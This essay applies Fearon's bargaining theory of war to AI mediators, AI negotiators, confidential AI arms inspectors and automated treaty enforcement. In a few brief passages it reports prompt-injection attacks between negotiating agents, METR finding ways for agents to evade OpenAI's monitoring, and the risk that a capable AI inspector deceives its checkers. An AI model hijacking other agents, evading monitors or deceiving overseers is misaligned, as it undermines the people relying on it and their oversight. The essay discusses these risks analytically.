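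A deal can also fail when both sides know all the facts, because nobody can make them keep it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. People who deal with each other repeatedly often behave well for fear of retaliation, but a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. For states, no peaceful settlement is safe from a surprise attack if

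p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

Here p_f is A's chance of winning if it attacks first, p_s is its chance if B does, and the right side is the total damage from the war as a share of the value of what is at stake. Nuclear weapons make that damage enormous, which normally keeps the peace. A first strike that destroyed the other side's weapons would increase the advantage of attacking first and greatly reduce the damage to the attacker. Fearon doubts that the temptation to attack first often causes wars by itself, but it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

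Shifts in power create a similar problem. Suppose the territory yields 10 points a year for ten years, and a declining country would have a 60% chance of winning a war today but would lose 15 points from the fighting itself. Fighting now is worth 60 − 15 = 45 points to it. From next year its chance of winning would be only 20%, so a war over the remaining 90 points would be worth 18 − 15 = 3 points, and its rival would not need to offer more than that. Even if the rising country gave up the whole first year's yield, the declining one would get only 13 points by waiting. More generous terms later would solve the problem, but the rising country would have no reason to keep a promise to provide them.

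*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It claims that the problems Fearon describes, especially the difficulty of making binding promises, create a significant risk of war as one country gets close to building it. The country that was behind could have reason to fight if it expected much worse terms once its rival had superintelligence, even if it didn't expect an attack.

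### How detection changes the choice

Arms control is usually a milder version of the gunslingers' problem, because a state that discovers cheating in time can still respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 points if it and its rival both comply with an agreement. It gains 30 if it cheats and is not caught, and loses 20 if the rival catches and punishes it. If d is the chance of getting caught, cheating gains the state an average of 30(1 − d) − 20d, or 30 − 50d, points.

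| Chance of getting caught | Expected value of cheating | Value of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 10 | Cheat |
| 30% | 15 | 10 | Cheat |
| 40% | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 60% | 0 | 10 | Comply |
| 90% | −15 | 10 | Comply |

Better monitoring can therefore get a state to comply even if its aims have not changed. But the table assumes that states caught cheating are always punished. If a state that is caught escapes punishment half the time and keeps its 30 points, the chance of detection must exceed 80% before compliance is the better choice. If nobody punishes violations, even perfect detection makes no difference.

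### AI mediators and negotiators

A mediator can help with private information because each side may tell a neutral party things it would hide from its opponent. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tests an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms, and the system revises the statement.

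The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus if the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Groups that used the AI also ended up less divided, while groups that only exchanged opinions did not. The AI's advantage was modest and the human mediators were amateurs, but the system used a language model from 2022, and today's models are far more capable. A greater limitation is that participants only had to endorse a paragraph, without giving anything up.

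In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied people with money at stake. Each of 164 participants played an online seller in a dispute with a customer over a basketball jersey, and could earn up to $3 extra by getting what mattered most to them. An AI model played the customer in every dispute. The researchers assigned each dispute an AI mediator based on GPT-5, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator.

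| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences are small enough to be chance. The AI did calm sellers down, and the share of negative emotion in their messages fell from 24% to 18% after it spoke. It also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Arms control negotiators need this skill when, for example, one country cares most about the number of missiles and the other about inspections. But the researchers gave every mediator a list of what both sides wanted, and the bonus encouraged sellers to fill it in honestly. Governments hide this information, so the experiment left out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding out what each side wants.

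AI agents can reach agreement with each other even when one side has some information the other lacks. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, though they took about three rounds when a perfectly rational pair would average 1.25. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found that better models did not negotiate better, so the benefit of using a stronger model may depend on the task or may be recent. Liang and Xu also gave their agents formulas for the value of every contract, and no government has such a formula for its security.

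Diplomats already use AI, mostly to prepare their own side. The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026) describes how Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built an assistant that organises speeches and transcripts. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian negotiator in the talks over Ukraine, said in November 2026 that AI could suggest how a draft agreement might better reflect Russia's position.

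Such assistants could find trades that tired diplomats miss, or help each side hold out for more. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports both tendencies in a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents. Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals, while dominant agents took a larger share of the value in the deals they made. A government that tells its AI to win may therefore end up with no agreement. Some entrants also succeeded with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the other side's AI in an ordinary message. A foreign ministry would need to be sure its own assistant could resist this.

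### Forecasts that both sides believe

Russia and Japan might have settled in 1904 if both had trusted the same estimate of who would win. AI forecasters are now good enough that using them to provide such estimates is worth considering. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

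Forecasting a war is harder than answering forecasting-contest questions, because the outcome depends on secrets and there are few past cases for testing a forecaster's accuracy. In 1904, most European observers expected Russia to defeat Japan. An AI using all the public information might have made the same forecast, which would have made Russia even less willing to compromise.

Shared forecasts could still correct mistakes not caused by secrecy. When an opponent refuses to back down, a government that reasons well should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had drawn this conclusion during a crisis. He suggested that errors of judgement may explain more disagreements about military strength than hidden information does. An AI adviser could point out such errors to one government without any agreement between rivals.

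### Inspecting without revealing secrets

Some governments refuse arms inspections to protect their secrets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest using AI inspectors that both sides trust not to leak them. For example, the host country might put the system in a sealed room, let it examine a warhead or a laboratory's full records, and allow it to answer only yes or no to whether the evidence matches the country's declaration. The host could then destroy the system's memory, which it can't do with a human inspector.

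The number of questions matters as much as the form of the answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between about a million (2^20) possibilities, so an inspector free to keep asking could work out the design of a warhead or a new drug. The two countries would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

A bare "no" also gives the accused country no specific claim to rebut and the accuser no evidence to show its allies. One solution would be to follow a "no" with a short visit by human inspectors, under agreed limits. A "yes" has a different weakness. It could confirm that a declared object is what the host says it is, but not that the country has declared everything.

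Continuous monitoring can follow the same principle. A DNA supplier's software could report that it had screened every order, and how many it had refused, without revealing what any customer was making. This should be easiest in civilian industries, where the secrets are commercial and a leak would not expose a country to attack.

### Automatic enforcement

The gunslingers need a sheriff to enforce an agreement. Better information can't solve their problem, because each already knows exactly what the other wants. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that sufficiently reliable AI could enforce some parts of a treaty. Two countries might each pay a deposit into a fund in a neutral country, and the AI would hand over the deposit of whichever one it found cheating. With the payoffs used earlier, if punishment after detection were certain rather than 50% likely, the detection rate needed for compliance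 would fall from 80% to 40%.

Errors would then do more harm, because no diplomat could quietly ignore a false alarm. If the system wrongly punished an honest state 5% of the time, complying would be worth 8.5 points instead of 10. If it did so a third of the time, complying would be worth nothing.

A deposit also deters only violations worth less than the deposit, and a country on the verge of military dominance would willingly give it up. Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving away part of its new strength, as European states did when they compensated each other for gains in territory. The country leading in advanced AI might do the same by sharing access to the strongest systems, but it would have to do so before its lead became decisive.

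*Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, an analysis of peace scenarios for Ukraine by the American think tank CSIS, finds that lasting agreements need outside mediators, security guarantees and enforcement. AI could speed up mediation and monitoring, but a security guarantee still depends on the military force behind it.

### From volunteers to governments

AI mediation has come closest to a real war in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online discussions, and each group wrote down what it would not do and what it would not accept from the others. About 120 people then took part in a joint discussion. Software picked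 out statements with support on every side, a language model combined them into clear wording, and people from each side reviewed the result before a final vote with no AI involved.

All five of their demands to world leaders won at least 90% support in each group, and they ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. This was an achievement, because many people had doubted that the groups could hold a constructive discussion at all. But everyone involved already worked for peace, and the governments and armed groups fighting the war took no part. Konya and colleagues warn that the results do not represent the wider Israeli and Palestinian populations.

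Mediating between governments is harder than mediating between volunteers. Tessler and colleagues say that their method needs people who contribute in good faith, whereas a negotiator may have orders to mislead the mediator. Unlike a volunteer, who can change her mind in an hour, a president also has to persuade a parliament, an army and the voters. Some voters may also object to an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join discussions run by AI, particularly if they were already sceptical of the technology.

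Poor advice could also do more damage in a war than in a minor dispute. In July 2025 IFIT, an organisation that works on conflict resolution, reported that six leading AI models gave dangerous advice about conflicts without making checks that any human mediator would consider essential. Newer models may do better. On this evidence, AI mediation looks most useful in unofficial talks, where participants can explore ideas without committing their governments, and in technical negotiations where both sides already want a deal.

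### Who could trust the system

Rival states would have to agree on who trains a shared AI system. In tests where both negotiators ran on the same company's models, Liang and Xu found that buyers got 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Nobody is known to have intended these differences. The results suggest that an AI mediator built in America or China could favour one side's position without its makers noticing, and the other side would suspect that the makers knew.

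One answer is to let people inspect part of the system. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that the Habermas Machine counts its simulated votes by a fixed rule, which anyone can examine and change. The models that write the statements and predict the votes are much harder to check. For instance, after processing participants' criticisms, the system gave minority views more weight than their numbers justified, which the researchers discovered only by testing it.

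Two reviews from October 2026 show how difficult such checks are even when the developer cooperates. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR describes a three-week test of the software OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents. Two outside researchers with extensive access found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, in which models train by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

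METR's other review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That reasoning gives little support for relying on AI to verify a treaty, because an AI inspector capable enough to uncover a hidden weapons programme might also be capable enough to deceive the people checking it. A government would also have much less access to a rival's system than METR had to these companies' systems.

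Rivals could avoid much of this problem by using advanced AI only where they don't have to share it. Each government could use its own system to search for suspicious signs, then use a much simpler shared system to check what it finds. A program that compares a radiation reading with an agreed limit can be short enough for experts from both countries to read every line. The countries would still have to trust the detector and the computer, but engineers can inspect a simple device far more thoroughly than anyone can yet inspect a large AI model.

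### Who would control the monitors

A small group could use a system that finds hidden weapons laboratories to find dissidents' printing presses too, and so keep itself in power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry that humanity might lock in choices before it is wise enough to choose well. The danger of abuse is greatest with the surveillance of whole populations that Bostrom considered for a vulnerable world, but a treaty between states could also lead to abuse. For example, two powerful countries might agree to monitor each other lightly and everyone else closely.

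Replacing people with AI also removes a traditional check on power. An inspector can refuse to falsify a report and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automatic system does what its controllers tell it to, or what its training has led it to do. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting each system to one kind of material or site, requiring keys from several countries to change it, and making its authority expire unless they renew it. Governments could agree on these limits most easily before anyone knew who would benefit from removing them.

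In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued publicly over a broader version of this question. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

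Amodei's distinction is useful for treaties, though it is less clear when an AI also enforces them. An AI that reports whether somebody has broken a seal is completing a task, but one that decides a country has violated a treaty and then punishes it is much closer to governing. The two countries could leave that decision to people by letting the AI freeze a deposit but not transfer it until a joint panel confirmed the violation. The panel would protect an honest country from a false alarm, but it could also deadlock. If the panel punished only half of the violations the AI found, the detection rate needed for compliance would go back up to 80%.
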